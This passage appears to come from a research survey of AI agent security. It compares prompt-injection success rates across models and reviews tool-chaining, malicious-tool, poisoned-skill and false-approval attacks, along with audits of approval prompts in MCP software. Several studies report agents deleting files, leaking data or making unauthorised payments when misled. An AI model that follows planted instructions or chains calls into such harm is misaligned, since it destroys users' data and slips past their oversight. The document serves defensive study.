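| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, then 0% | 10, then 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions. In browsing, Anthropic combined them with a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls.

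The high coding rates come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter diverted about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. The rate for the whole system matters more to users, because they cannot choose which model answers.

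In OpenAI's internal test, attacks succeeded on 0.21% of queries to GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. The internal attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. Astra's internal score may therefore be partly due to training against the same kind of attacker, and Gray Swan's outside test is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks.

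Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic released its new models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the Fable 5.1 rates are for the previous version.

### One attempt and many attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues' calculation for repeated attempts rests on a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

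chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, the chance is 18.3% in 10 attempts, 63.6% in 50 and 98.2% in 200.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that attempts are independent. Published results contradict this. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, computer-use attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Under both assumptions, the second figure would have been practically 100%.

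| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1, browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

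The formula overestimates the success rate in every row because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 2%, for which the formula predicts a 98.2% success rate after 200 attempts, but the attacker would succeed in only about half of the scenarios. Using an average rate therefore gives an upper estimate when scenarios differ. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, since p rises with each attempt.

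Attackers can target many people at once. Anthropic gives the example of a single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack has a 0.1% chance of working on each agent that reads it, the attacker can expect one victim on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one victim is about 63%. If all thousand agents used the same model and always reacted the same way, there would be either no victims or a thousand.

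### Destructive actions and leaks

Few of these results show how often an agent would delete something or make a payment. Gray Swan's scenarios include data theft, data destruction, system takeover and unauthorised payments, but both companies publish one rate for all four. The headline rates for DTap and AgentDyn also combine different goals. LLMail-Inject tested only whether an assistant would send an unauthorised email.

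DTap divides its results by type of risk within each domain. In customer relationship management, agents were highly vulnerable to both data theft and "dangerous actions", and much less so to requests for fraudulent or otherwise prohibited content. Chen and colleagues explain that harmful tool calls can look like legitimate steps in a task, whereas models have learned to recognise prohibited text. The customer relationship management results suggest that agents are not reliably more careful about actions than about leaks. Individual DTap cases include the mass deletion of personal files and a payment to the attacker, but they do not show how often such attacks succeed.

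Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 attack studies and 11 benchmarks in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*. They found that the studies measured outcomes in different ways and often kept incomplete records of what the agent had done, which limits comparison between them.

OpenAI does separate these outcomes in another test, which placed agents in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI's description mentions no planted instructions, so the results measure the agents' own mistakes.

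| Outcome, without a policy on when to ask the user | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 13 times as often as it took destructive actions. Part of the gap may come from how tempting OpenAI made each kind of task, but a rate that pooled the two would have been a poor estimate of either risk.

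## Experiments with chains of tool calls

An agent can also do harm through a series of tool calls that would each be acceptable alone. In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), the user asks the agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains it, and finally to free up space by deleting all archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

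### How acceptable calls add up to harm

The harm in this example comes from the order of the calls. If the agent clears out the archives first, the same three calls leave a copy of the document.

| Harmful order | Copies left | Harmless order | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the document | Original and archive | Delete all archives | Original |
| Delete the original | Archive | Compress the document | Original and archive |
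| Delete all archives | None | Delete the original | Archive |

A rule that applies to one call at a time, such as "this user may delete archives", gives the same result in both orders. A check would have to test whether the original still exists to tell the two orders apart.

In other chains, the harm comes from data that the agent carries from one call to the next. Agents often have good reason to read a settings file or send an email, but an agent that copies passwords from the file into the email has leaked them. Here the last call does contain evidence of the harm, because its arguments include the recipient and the text.

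Researchers use "chaining" for three kinds of attack. In the first, the user leads the agent through the steps over several turns. In the second, a stranger plants text that sets off a series of calls. In the third, an attacker publishes a malicious tool or set of instructions that becomes one step in an honest user's work. Success rates for the three are not comparable because the attackers control different things.

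### When the user is the attacker

In STAC, the attacker types the requests, perhaps from a compromised account or through an agent that several people share. The attacker knows which tools and data the agent has but cannot change the tools or plant text in their results. Li, He and colleagues built 483 cases in 66 simulated environments, including a bank, a travel service and an office. Each case has a chain of two to six tool calls, and only the last call is meant to be harmful.

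Each agent under test received a prepared conversation in which the early tool calls had already been made. The attacker then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last one. GPT-4.1 judged progress towards the attacker's goal on a seven-point scale, and only the top rating counted as a success.

The average attack success rate across eight models was 80.0% after one turn and 91.2% after three. After three turns, seven of the models had rates between 91.3% and 95.0%, while Magistral-Small had a rate of 77.8%. Magistral-Small seldom refused, so its rate was apparently lower because it sometimes failed to complete the request. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025.

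The prepared conversation accounts for only part of these rates. On 390 of the cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with the conversation and 72.8% of the time when the attacker made a single request for the final action, a difference of about 22 percentage points. Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged the results, and no person checked its verdicts.

The rate was much lower with real tools and a less knowledgeable attacker. Li, He and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to working MCP servers for files and web browsing, and the attacker saw only the tool definitions. They report success rates of 35.5% with a prepared chain and 12.5% without one on 32 matched tasks. However, 35.5% does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 32, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same runs.

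They also tested a prompt that told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each call. The prompt lowered the attack success rate after one turn from 87.4% to 58.6%, but after three turns the rate was 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the prompt. Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments worked better, lowering the three-turn rate to 78.1%. An agent can evidently miss cumulative harm even when it has the full history and is told to look for it.

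*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the STAC design and allowed the attacker up to 20 turns. Its "tool chaining" attacks succeeded 94.6% of the time against GPT-5.1, 95.9% against Gemini 3 Flash and 73.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests, the attacker tried to persuade the agent to carry out the whole malicious task instead of leading it through individual calls. These attacks succeeded only 27.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

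In these tests the user requested the harmful result, so the rates measure unauthorised actions only if that user is an attacker using someone else's account or a shared agent.

### When planted text starts the chain

AgentLAB also tests "task injection", an attack in which the user is honest. The attacker plants text in several successive tool results. Together, these texts lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's goal through intermediate steps that seem to belong to the task. An evaluator then compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence for the attacker's goal. Jiang and colleagues compared this attack with a single planted instruction.

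| Model | Single planted instruction | Text spread over several results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Spreading the text over several steps raised the rate for five of the six models, but the number of steps may not be the only reason. The single instruction used AgentDojo's template, which newer models may recognise, while the longer attack used new wording and could adapt to what the agent did. GPT-5.1's rise from 2.1% to 21.5% may be due as much to those differences as to the chain.

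Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these planted chains but completed 73.3% of the chains that a malicious user led it through. A good score on one kind of chaining is therefore poor evidence of resistance to the other. The benchmark's overall averages don't show this difference, and the average for GPT-5.1 also appears to be wrong. The paper reports 69.9%, but the model's five separate rates average 60.2%.

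In another set of tests, the planted text entered the agent's long-term memory as a supposed user preference and influenced a later task. These attacks succeeded 34.6% to 67.3% of the time, and 38.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A log of the later task alone would not show where the false preference came from.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues studied data theft through ordinary MCP tools. Their chains need one tool that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends text out. None of the tools has to be malicious.

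To find out how common such tools are, they examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers. A language model and three human reviewers selected 5,666 based on their descriptions, and test runs then confirmed at least one of the three abilities in 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools examined. Of these 1,062 tools, which came from 370 servers, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data, 190 could send data out, and two could do all three.

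Most of these tools work as intended, since a tool for fetching web pages, for example, has to bring in outside text. The census counts tools that could be used as part of an attack, and a user is exposed only if the host connects tools that together cover all three abilities. The true number is probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to get.

Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains, mostly from popular tools, and ran each one ten times in Cursor with its default model. A run counted as a success if the private data went to the intended recipient. Their headline result is that nine of the ten chains worked at least once, but the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs. The best chain worked eight times out of ten. The one that never worked combined largely unrelated tools for web pages, work plans and a music collection.

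The experiments also tested one chain, which read a local file and emailed its contents, in five applications with several models and three styles of planted text.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| Cursor's default model | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |

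Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model behaves similarly in different applications, but GPT-4.1 is an exception. Nine of its 12 successes came from 15 runs in Codex, and the other three came from 60 runs across the other four applications.

### When a malicious tool joins honest work

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, February 2026) tested malicious tools that pose as companions to legitimate ones. Such a tool might appear to prepare another tool's input or check its output. If the agent calls it just before or after the legitimate tool, it can collect the data the agent passes to it ("harvesting") or return false data ("polluting"). One demonstration tool, presented as a check on financial data, raised the stock prices in that data by 10%.

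The researchers started with 281 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections and could set up 66 of them for testing. An automated system created malicious companion tools for each and ran agents on tasks that needed the legitimate tool. It made five attempts with the companion placed before the legitimate tool and five with it placed after. A tool counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, and the researchers confirmed the results by hand.

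Agents called the malicious companion alongside 50 of the 66 tools. Harvesting worked for 48 of the 66 and polluting for 45. The paper's introduction describes the last two figures as shares of the 50, but its results table shows they are shares of all 66.

A follow-up test on ten of the 50 vulnerable tools gives average rates over repeated attempts, which show better how reliable the attack was.

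| Position of the malicious tool | Agent called it | Harvesting worked | Polluting worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legitimate tool | 77.8% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| After the legitimate tool | 73.3% | 45.8% | 40.7% |

Even these rates are probably too high for the full set of 66, because all ten tools had already proved vulnerable.

When the companion tool was placed first, GPT-4o called it in 75.2% of runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 57.9% and Llama 4 Scout in 25.9%. Li, Cui and colleagues suggest that stronger models better understand how two tools relate and are therefore easier to mislead. That may be true, but they developed the malicious tools using GPT-4o, which would also favour attacks on that model. Llama 4 Scout also made many invalid calls.

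### When malicious skills pass on a false approval

In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. Agents often use several skills in one task, and anyone can publish one in a public collection.

In this attack, one skill leads the agent to write falsely in a progress record that the user approved an action, and a later skill leads it to act on that record. For example, a user asks for a summary of some files and says to keep the originals. The agent writes the summary, records that a source file is approved for cleanup, and later deletes the file.

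Six models each attempted 115 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal. An attempt counted as a success only if the researchers observed an effect. For deletion, they identified the file beforehand and checked that it was gone. An attempt in which the agent never used the malicious skills counted as a failure.

| Model | File deletion (25 tasks) | All four goals (115 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
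| GPT-5.4 | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 68.0% | 59.1% |
| All six | 79.3% | 74.2% (512 of 690) |

The other three goals were sending task files elsewhere (73.3% success), running a script from outside (75.3%) and writing content that contradicted its source (69.9%). Deletion succeeded more often than any of these. This study gives a separate rate for deletion, unlike most of the benchmarks of poisoned descriptions and documents.

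This result contrasts sharply with the twelve-framework test of poisoned tools, where attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only 1.9% of the time. One likely reason is that agents are supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so they have less reason to reject them. The attacks were also stronger, because Dong and colleagues had revised the chains after trial runs.

They ran three variations to see how much the chain itself mattered.

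| Version of the attack | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Full chain, but the record denies approval | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| All the instructions in one skill | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| One skill that states the goal openly | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The chain made a much larger difference here than in STAC. Merging the skills also changed how the agent kept its intermediate notes, so the comparison does not show which change mattered more. For file deletion alone, the merged skill still succeeded in 56.0% of GPT-5.4's runs. The second row is also worrying, because agents sometimes took the action even though their record showed that nobody had approved it.

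Users would have seen little sign of the attack in the finished work, since GPT-5.4's score on the original tasks changed by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. In a further test, the skills made agents repeat completed work, and average token use rose to between 2.2 and 36.4 times the normal amount, depending on the model.

Dong and colleagues then tried a defence on GPT-5.4. After each skill ran, software listed the files the agent had created or changed. They also prompted the agent to treat these files as untrusted and check them against the user's request before acting on them.

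| GPT-5.4 | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all four goals | 97 of 115 | 68 of 115 |
| Successful file deletions | 21 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Checks passed on 72 honest tasks, with no attack | 86.7% | 56.3% |

The defence stopped 30% of the successful attacks, but it also reduced passed checks on honest work by 35%. The last row counts individual checks, and a task can have several, so the share of tasks completed may have changed by a different amount. Few users would accept that loss for a defence that left most attacks working and barely affected deletions. Dong and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the defence, so attackers who knew about it might succeed more often.

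The defence also left the final decision to the model. Other designs use software outside the model to track where data came from and block certain calls.

### Flaws in real agent applications

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) searched for dangerous tool chains in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. They traced how outside input could pass from tool to tool and reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or querying a database. They then ran the applications with GPT-5.1 to confirm each flaw.

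Of the 365 flaws confirmed in 19 of the 20 applications, 302 (83%) required more than one tool. In the main example, a user asks the agent to fix a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program on the user's computer.

The attacker was the user in 225 of the 365 flaws. The other 140 involved outside content, such as a web page, so they are closer to the experiments with planted text.

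The number of flaws Wu and colleagues found is not an attack success rate. They revised each request until the agent followed the intended chain five times in a row, so the count does not show how often everyday requests lead to the same calls. For the 121 flaws that involved running a command, they required only that attacker-influenced input reach the operation, not that it cause damage.

The model's caution hid many of the flaws without removing them. In a sample of 100 confirmed flaws, the original harmful input worked in 18.2% of runs, and altered versions worked in 88.6%.

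### What a person approving each call would see

None of the six studies measured how people respond to approval prompts, so the last column below is inferred from the design of each attack.

| Study | Approval step in the test | What a prompt for each call would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues (user as attacker) | None | Nothing new to the attacker, who would be the one approving. A second person would see a request to delete archives, but not that one held the last copy |
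| Jiang and colleagues (planted text) | None described | An unexpected final call, although the steps before it could make it seem related to the task |
| Zhao and colleagues (planted text) | Switched off | A private file being read and a message to an unknown address, after a request to fetch a web page |
| Li, Cui and colleagues (malicious tool) | None in the main test | A call to a tool that seems helpful. Harvested data would appear only in the arguments, and a false result only after the call |
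| Dong and colleagues (malicious skills) | None outside the model | The deletion of a file that the user had asked to keep. False content would be harder to spot |
| Wu and colleagues (application flaws) | Treated as one reason a chain might fail to run | A request to run a file, probably without the file's contents |

User approval would probably help most against the attacks in *Parasites in the Toolchain* and against deletion by malicious skills, because in those cases a single call clearly conflicts with the user's request. The approval prompt would have to show the file or recipient, and the user would have to read it. Approval would help least in the archive example, where the last call looks the same whether it is harmless or disastrous.

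Dong and colleagues prove a general limit on checks of this kind. Suppose a check has only a limited view of the situation, such as one record. Let P₊ be the distribution of views when the user's request permits the action, and P₋ the distribution when it forbids the action. The check allows the action with some probability that depends only on the view. Then:

share of forbidden actions allowed + share of permitted actions refused ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

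TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound follows because the left side equals 1 minus the difference between how often the check allows permitted actions and how often it allows forbidden ones, and that difference cannot exceed TV.

If permitted and forbidden actions look identical to a check, its two error rates add up to exactly 1. A check that lets through only 10% of forbidden actions must refuse 90% of permitted ones. Dong and colleagues state the result for records that skills produce, but the same arithmetic applies to a person who sees only one call. Reducing the combined error requires more information, such as the original request or the current state of the files. Dong and colleagues did not estimate the two distributions, so the result does not show how often real calls are this hard to tell apart.

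People may also approve calls without much thought. Li, Cui and colleagues tried their attack on IsolateGPT, an experimental system that asks the user for permission before one tool gets another's data. In all ten runs, the agent's plan placed the malicious tool straight after the legitimate one. They argue that users tire of permission prompts and that the malicious tool would seem to belong in the task, but they did not test either claim with users.

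Zhao and colleagues set their applications to run tool calls automatically, and they acknowledge that confirmation steps or manual review may lower the attacks' success rates in real use. They do not consider such steps a reliable defence, partly because many people turn them off. They cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let the agent run without approving its actions.

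## Source-code audits of who asks before a destructive call

An approval step protects users only if the software includes one and it is switched on. Most attack tests ran agents with no one to ask for approval, so they don't show how common such steps are. Yao and colleagues read the source code of servers and hosts to find out. They assumed that neither was malicious but the model might still make a destructive call, either because of a planted instruction or because it misread the task.

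### How servers confirm destructive calls

The official MCP registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Yao and colleagues took the 200 with the most stars (a rough measure of popularity) and 800 at random from the rest. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because the name contained a verb such as "delete". The researchers closely read a sample of 366 flagged tools and found that 269 were destructive.

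They sorted these tools into five tiers by what happens under the server's default settings.

| Tier | What happens by default | Estimated share of all destructive tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The tool runs, and no label marks it as destructive | 70% (43% to 88%) |
| T1 | The tool runs, but a label marks it as destructive | 20% (6% to 44%) |
| T2 | The tool needs a confirmation argument or code, which the model can supply | 8.9% (4.4% to 16%) |
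| T3 | The server asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
| T4 | The server refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

Tools in the first two tiers have no server-side confirmation and make up an estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval: 82% to 95%). T3 and T4 tools are rare, but their exact shares are uncertain because the figures come from only three and five repositories, respectively.

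In the 200 most-starred repositories, 43% of flagged destructive tools were in T0, compared with 34% in the rest, so popular servers are not clearly built more carefully.

Because so few tools use elicitation, Yao and colleagues also read all 36 sampled repositories that mention it. They found 168 destructive tools that ask the user for confirmation by default. If the host cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to run, 100 fall back on a confirmation that the model can supply, and 30 run without any confirmation. In that case, more than three-quarters of the tools can run without the user's confirmation.

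Some developers rely on the host to ask for confirmation. A server that controls the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default. Its instructions say this is because MCP hosts check destructive calls themselves, but the audit of hosts shows that many do not.

### How reliable the 90% estimate is

The sample deliberately included more popular repositories and more tools with rare kinds of confirmation than a simple random draw would have. Yao and colleagues corrected for this by giving each tool a weight equal to the number of flagged tools it represents:

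weight = (repositories in the group / repositories sampled) × (flagged tools in the tier / flagged tools read)

For the randomly drawn repositories, the first factor is 17,354 / 800, or about 21.7. The program had provisionally placed 404 of their flagged tools in T0, and the researchers read 71 of those, so the second factor is about 5.7. Each of the 71 therefore represents about 123 tools. A T0 tool from the 200 most popular repositories represents only about 7, because the researchers included all 200. A tier's estimated share is the total weight of its destructive tools divided by the total weight of all destructive tools.

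The program that flagged the tools missed most of the destructive ones. In a check of 40 repositories, the researchers listed every tool and found 319 destructive ones. The program had flagged only 54 of them, and the 265 it missed were all in the three lowest tiers. The program uses confirmation code as one of its signals, so it tends to find the better-protected tools.

The 90% estimate includes a correction for the missed tools, so it depends heavily on those 40 repositories. This is one reason the intervals for T0 and T1 are so wide. The total for the two tiers is more stable. Leaving out any one of the 17 repositories with missed tools gives an estimate between 87% and 91%.

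Language models did most of the reading. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each classified every tool without access to the other's answers. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on its tier in 95%, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled the disagreements.

Two people then classified 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. Their agreed tier matched the models' tier for 58. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive and agreed with the models on 51 of those. The models had labelled the other five as destructive, but the people considered their actions, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. Applying this error rate to the whole sample would remove about 12% of the destructive tools. The models also chose the correct tier for all 24 tools in a test with known answers, including 20 whose confirmation code or labels the researchers had altered.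 The tiers are therefore quite reliable, but the count of destructive tools is probably somewhat too high.

### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, mostly popular projects. Of these, 25 are applications and 16 are developer kits, including agent frameworks. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent from a different company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

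| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Command-line and editor tools | Other applications | Developer kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| The tool's labels determine whether the host asks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No approval step | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 16 |

Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 applications. Most of the command-line and editor coding tools have some kind of check, and several, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, ask the user. Of the other 14 applications, which include chat programs and workflow platforms, only the chat program Jan asks.

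Some of the 32 have narrower checks that do not cover an ordinary deletion. The chat program LobeHub, for example, prompts for confirmation only on blacklisted shell commands and paths to files that hold passwords or keys.

Labelling a tool as destructive changed nothing on the default path in 39 of the 41 hosts, because some ask the user for confirmation with or without the label and the rest ignore it. The main exception is Codex CLI, which uses a tool's labels to determine whether to ask.

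None of the 16 developer kits requires human approval before a destructive call by default. Seven have a dedicated approval option that the programmer can switch on, five have a general way to insert a check before a call, and four have neither. Nine of the 16 were also among the eleven frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, none of which checked tool descriptions. With default settings, these nine therefore pass tool descriptions to the model unchecked and run the resulting calls without human approval.

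### How the two sides combine

The database server mentioned earlier goes ahead if the host cannot relay its confirmation request, so the server and host have to be judged together. These four examples show how the outcome depends on two properties of the host. The last column gives the outcome for a stricter server that refuses when it cannot request confirmation.

| Host | Asks before the call | Relays the server's question | Server that runs if it cannot ask | Server that refuses if it cannot ask |
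|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | Both ask | Both ask |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | Only the host asks | The host asks, then the server refuses |
| Goose | No | Yes | Only the server asks | Only the server asks |
| Cline | No | No | The database is deleted and nobody asks | The server refuses |

With Gemini CLI, the stricter server blocks a deletion that the user has just approved, because it cannot detect the host's prompt.

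Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host, applied the tools' weights and counted every host equally.

| What happens by default | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through the host | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks by another route, such as a web page | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
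| A language model in the host decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The call runs without approval | 60.7% | 74.9% |

The headline figure depends largely on which hosts were chosen. Where the host has no approval step, servers request the user's approval in only 3.3% of pairs, so the share of unapproved pairs is close to the share of hosts without an approval step, which is 64% of the applications and 78% of all hosts.

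Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%. This drop is consistent with almost none of the new products' pairs running without approval, since 60.7% of 25 applications and 47.5% of 32 are both about 15.2. The evidence for these products is weaker because the researchers relied on documentation instead of source code.

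The pairing uses only tools that the program flagged, and these are better protected than most. Including the tools it missed raises the unapproved share for all 41 hosts from 74.9% to 77.3%. The increase is small because servers rarely request approval in either group.

### What would reduce unapproved calls, and at what price

Yao and colleagues recalculated the results under three possible changes. The table gives their figures for the 25 open-source applications.

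| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless the server can get an answer from the user | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

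Making every host relay confirmation requests would achieve little because few servers send any. It would help with the database server, but not with the large majority of destructive tools.

Of the changes users might tolerate, the second has the largest benefit. A host would ask before every call unless the server had labelled the tool read-only or non-destructive, in line with the protocol's default for missing labels. The remaining 5.4% are mostly tools whose labels wrongly mark them as safe. Including the tools that the program missed raises the remainder to at least 10.6% across all hosts. The calculation also assumes that servers are honest, but a hostile one could avoid the prompt with a false label.

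Users would also be interrupted much more often. For tools that the program flagged but the coders judged harmless, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from about a third to more than four-fifths. If users responded by approving everything, much of the benefit would disappear.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 MCP servers at random from those that run on the user's own computer and are distributed through npm, the main service for JavaScript packages. Only 195 started and responded. These offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no safety labels. In an earlier set of 24 hand-picked servers, the figure was 41.5%, so studies of well-known servers probably overstate how common labelling is.

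Servers in the random sample labelled either all of their tools or none. Of the 194 that offered any tools, 122 labelled none. A host that asked for confirmation before using any unlabelled tool would interrupt the user on every call to those 122 servers, even calls that only read a list. Many of these prompts would disappear if each server's developer added accurate labels. Afsar's sample covers less than a third of the registry and excludes servers that run remotely, so the share of servers without labels could differ elsewhere.

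The third change prevents all unapproved calls but also blocks most legitimate ones. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse a call that the user had already approved in the host. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare to servers that they obtain human approval, so that a server could refuse a call only when nobody had asked the user.

### Other surveys of approval steps

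Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined many more hosts in less detail. They searched GitHub for projects with at least ten stars and used language models to identify 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. A model then read up to 20 relevant files from each project to find out which controls the application had.

| Control | Share of applications |
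|---|---|
| Records at least some MCP activity in a log | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance | 77.2% |
| Can stop a call until the user approves it | 37.2% (638 of 1,714) |
| Neither of the last two | 20.0% |

The most common combination, found in 40.0% of applications, was a log and a list of enabled tools, with no approval of individual calls. A log may help someone reconstruct a deletion, but it does not prevent one. Enabling a tool in advance does not confirm its later calls, because the user approves the tool before knowing which file or message the model will choose.

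The 37.2% is close to the 8 of 25 applications (32%) in which Yao and colleagues found a rule-based approval step on the default path, but Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, including one that the user has to switch on. They also included developer tools and software that only manages servers, which together make up 31.3% of their sample. Majeed and colleagues cite the chat program 5ire as an application that asks before each call, whereas Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The two studies may have read different versions or treated an optional setting differently.

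*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 coding agents, 27 of them classed as open-source. Three language models and two researchers rated ten security mechanisms in each agent, using documentation and any available source code. One mechanism was auto-approve, a mode that skips some or all confirmation prompts. The survey confirmed that 30 of the agents have this mode, and 26 of those leave it off by default.

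This is consistent with the contrast Yao and colleagues' audit found between coding tools and other applications. It doesn't prove that those 26 products ask before every MCP call, since a product can ask before running shell commands but run other tools without asking. The raters also could not settle 53.1% of their ratings for closed-source products, compared with 15.9% for open-source ones.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode all asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it operates. Closed products thus seem to ask more often than open-source applications, but five products from two companies are a small sample.

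Defaults can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans would replace approval prompts with a classifier, unless the user had already chosen another default. The classifier is a language model that blocks calls it classes as dangerous. Yao and colleagues put such decisions in a separate category from unapproved calls, so the 47.5% figure does not mean that a person approves the remaining 52.5%.

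### Why these are shares of software, not of users or calls

Yao and colleagues' percentages count combinations of tools and hosts, so they could overstate how many users are exposed. Suppose there were only two hosts, one that always asks and has a million users, and one that never asks and has a thousand. Half of the combinations would run without approval, but only about 0.1% of users would be exposed. The percentages could also understate exposure, because a few applications without an approval step could account for most of the destructive calls.

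A deletion tool that nobody has installed also counts as much as one that thousands of people use every day. Many of the pairs, such as a little-known payment server connected to a particular coding assistant, may never occur in practice.

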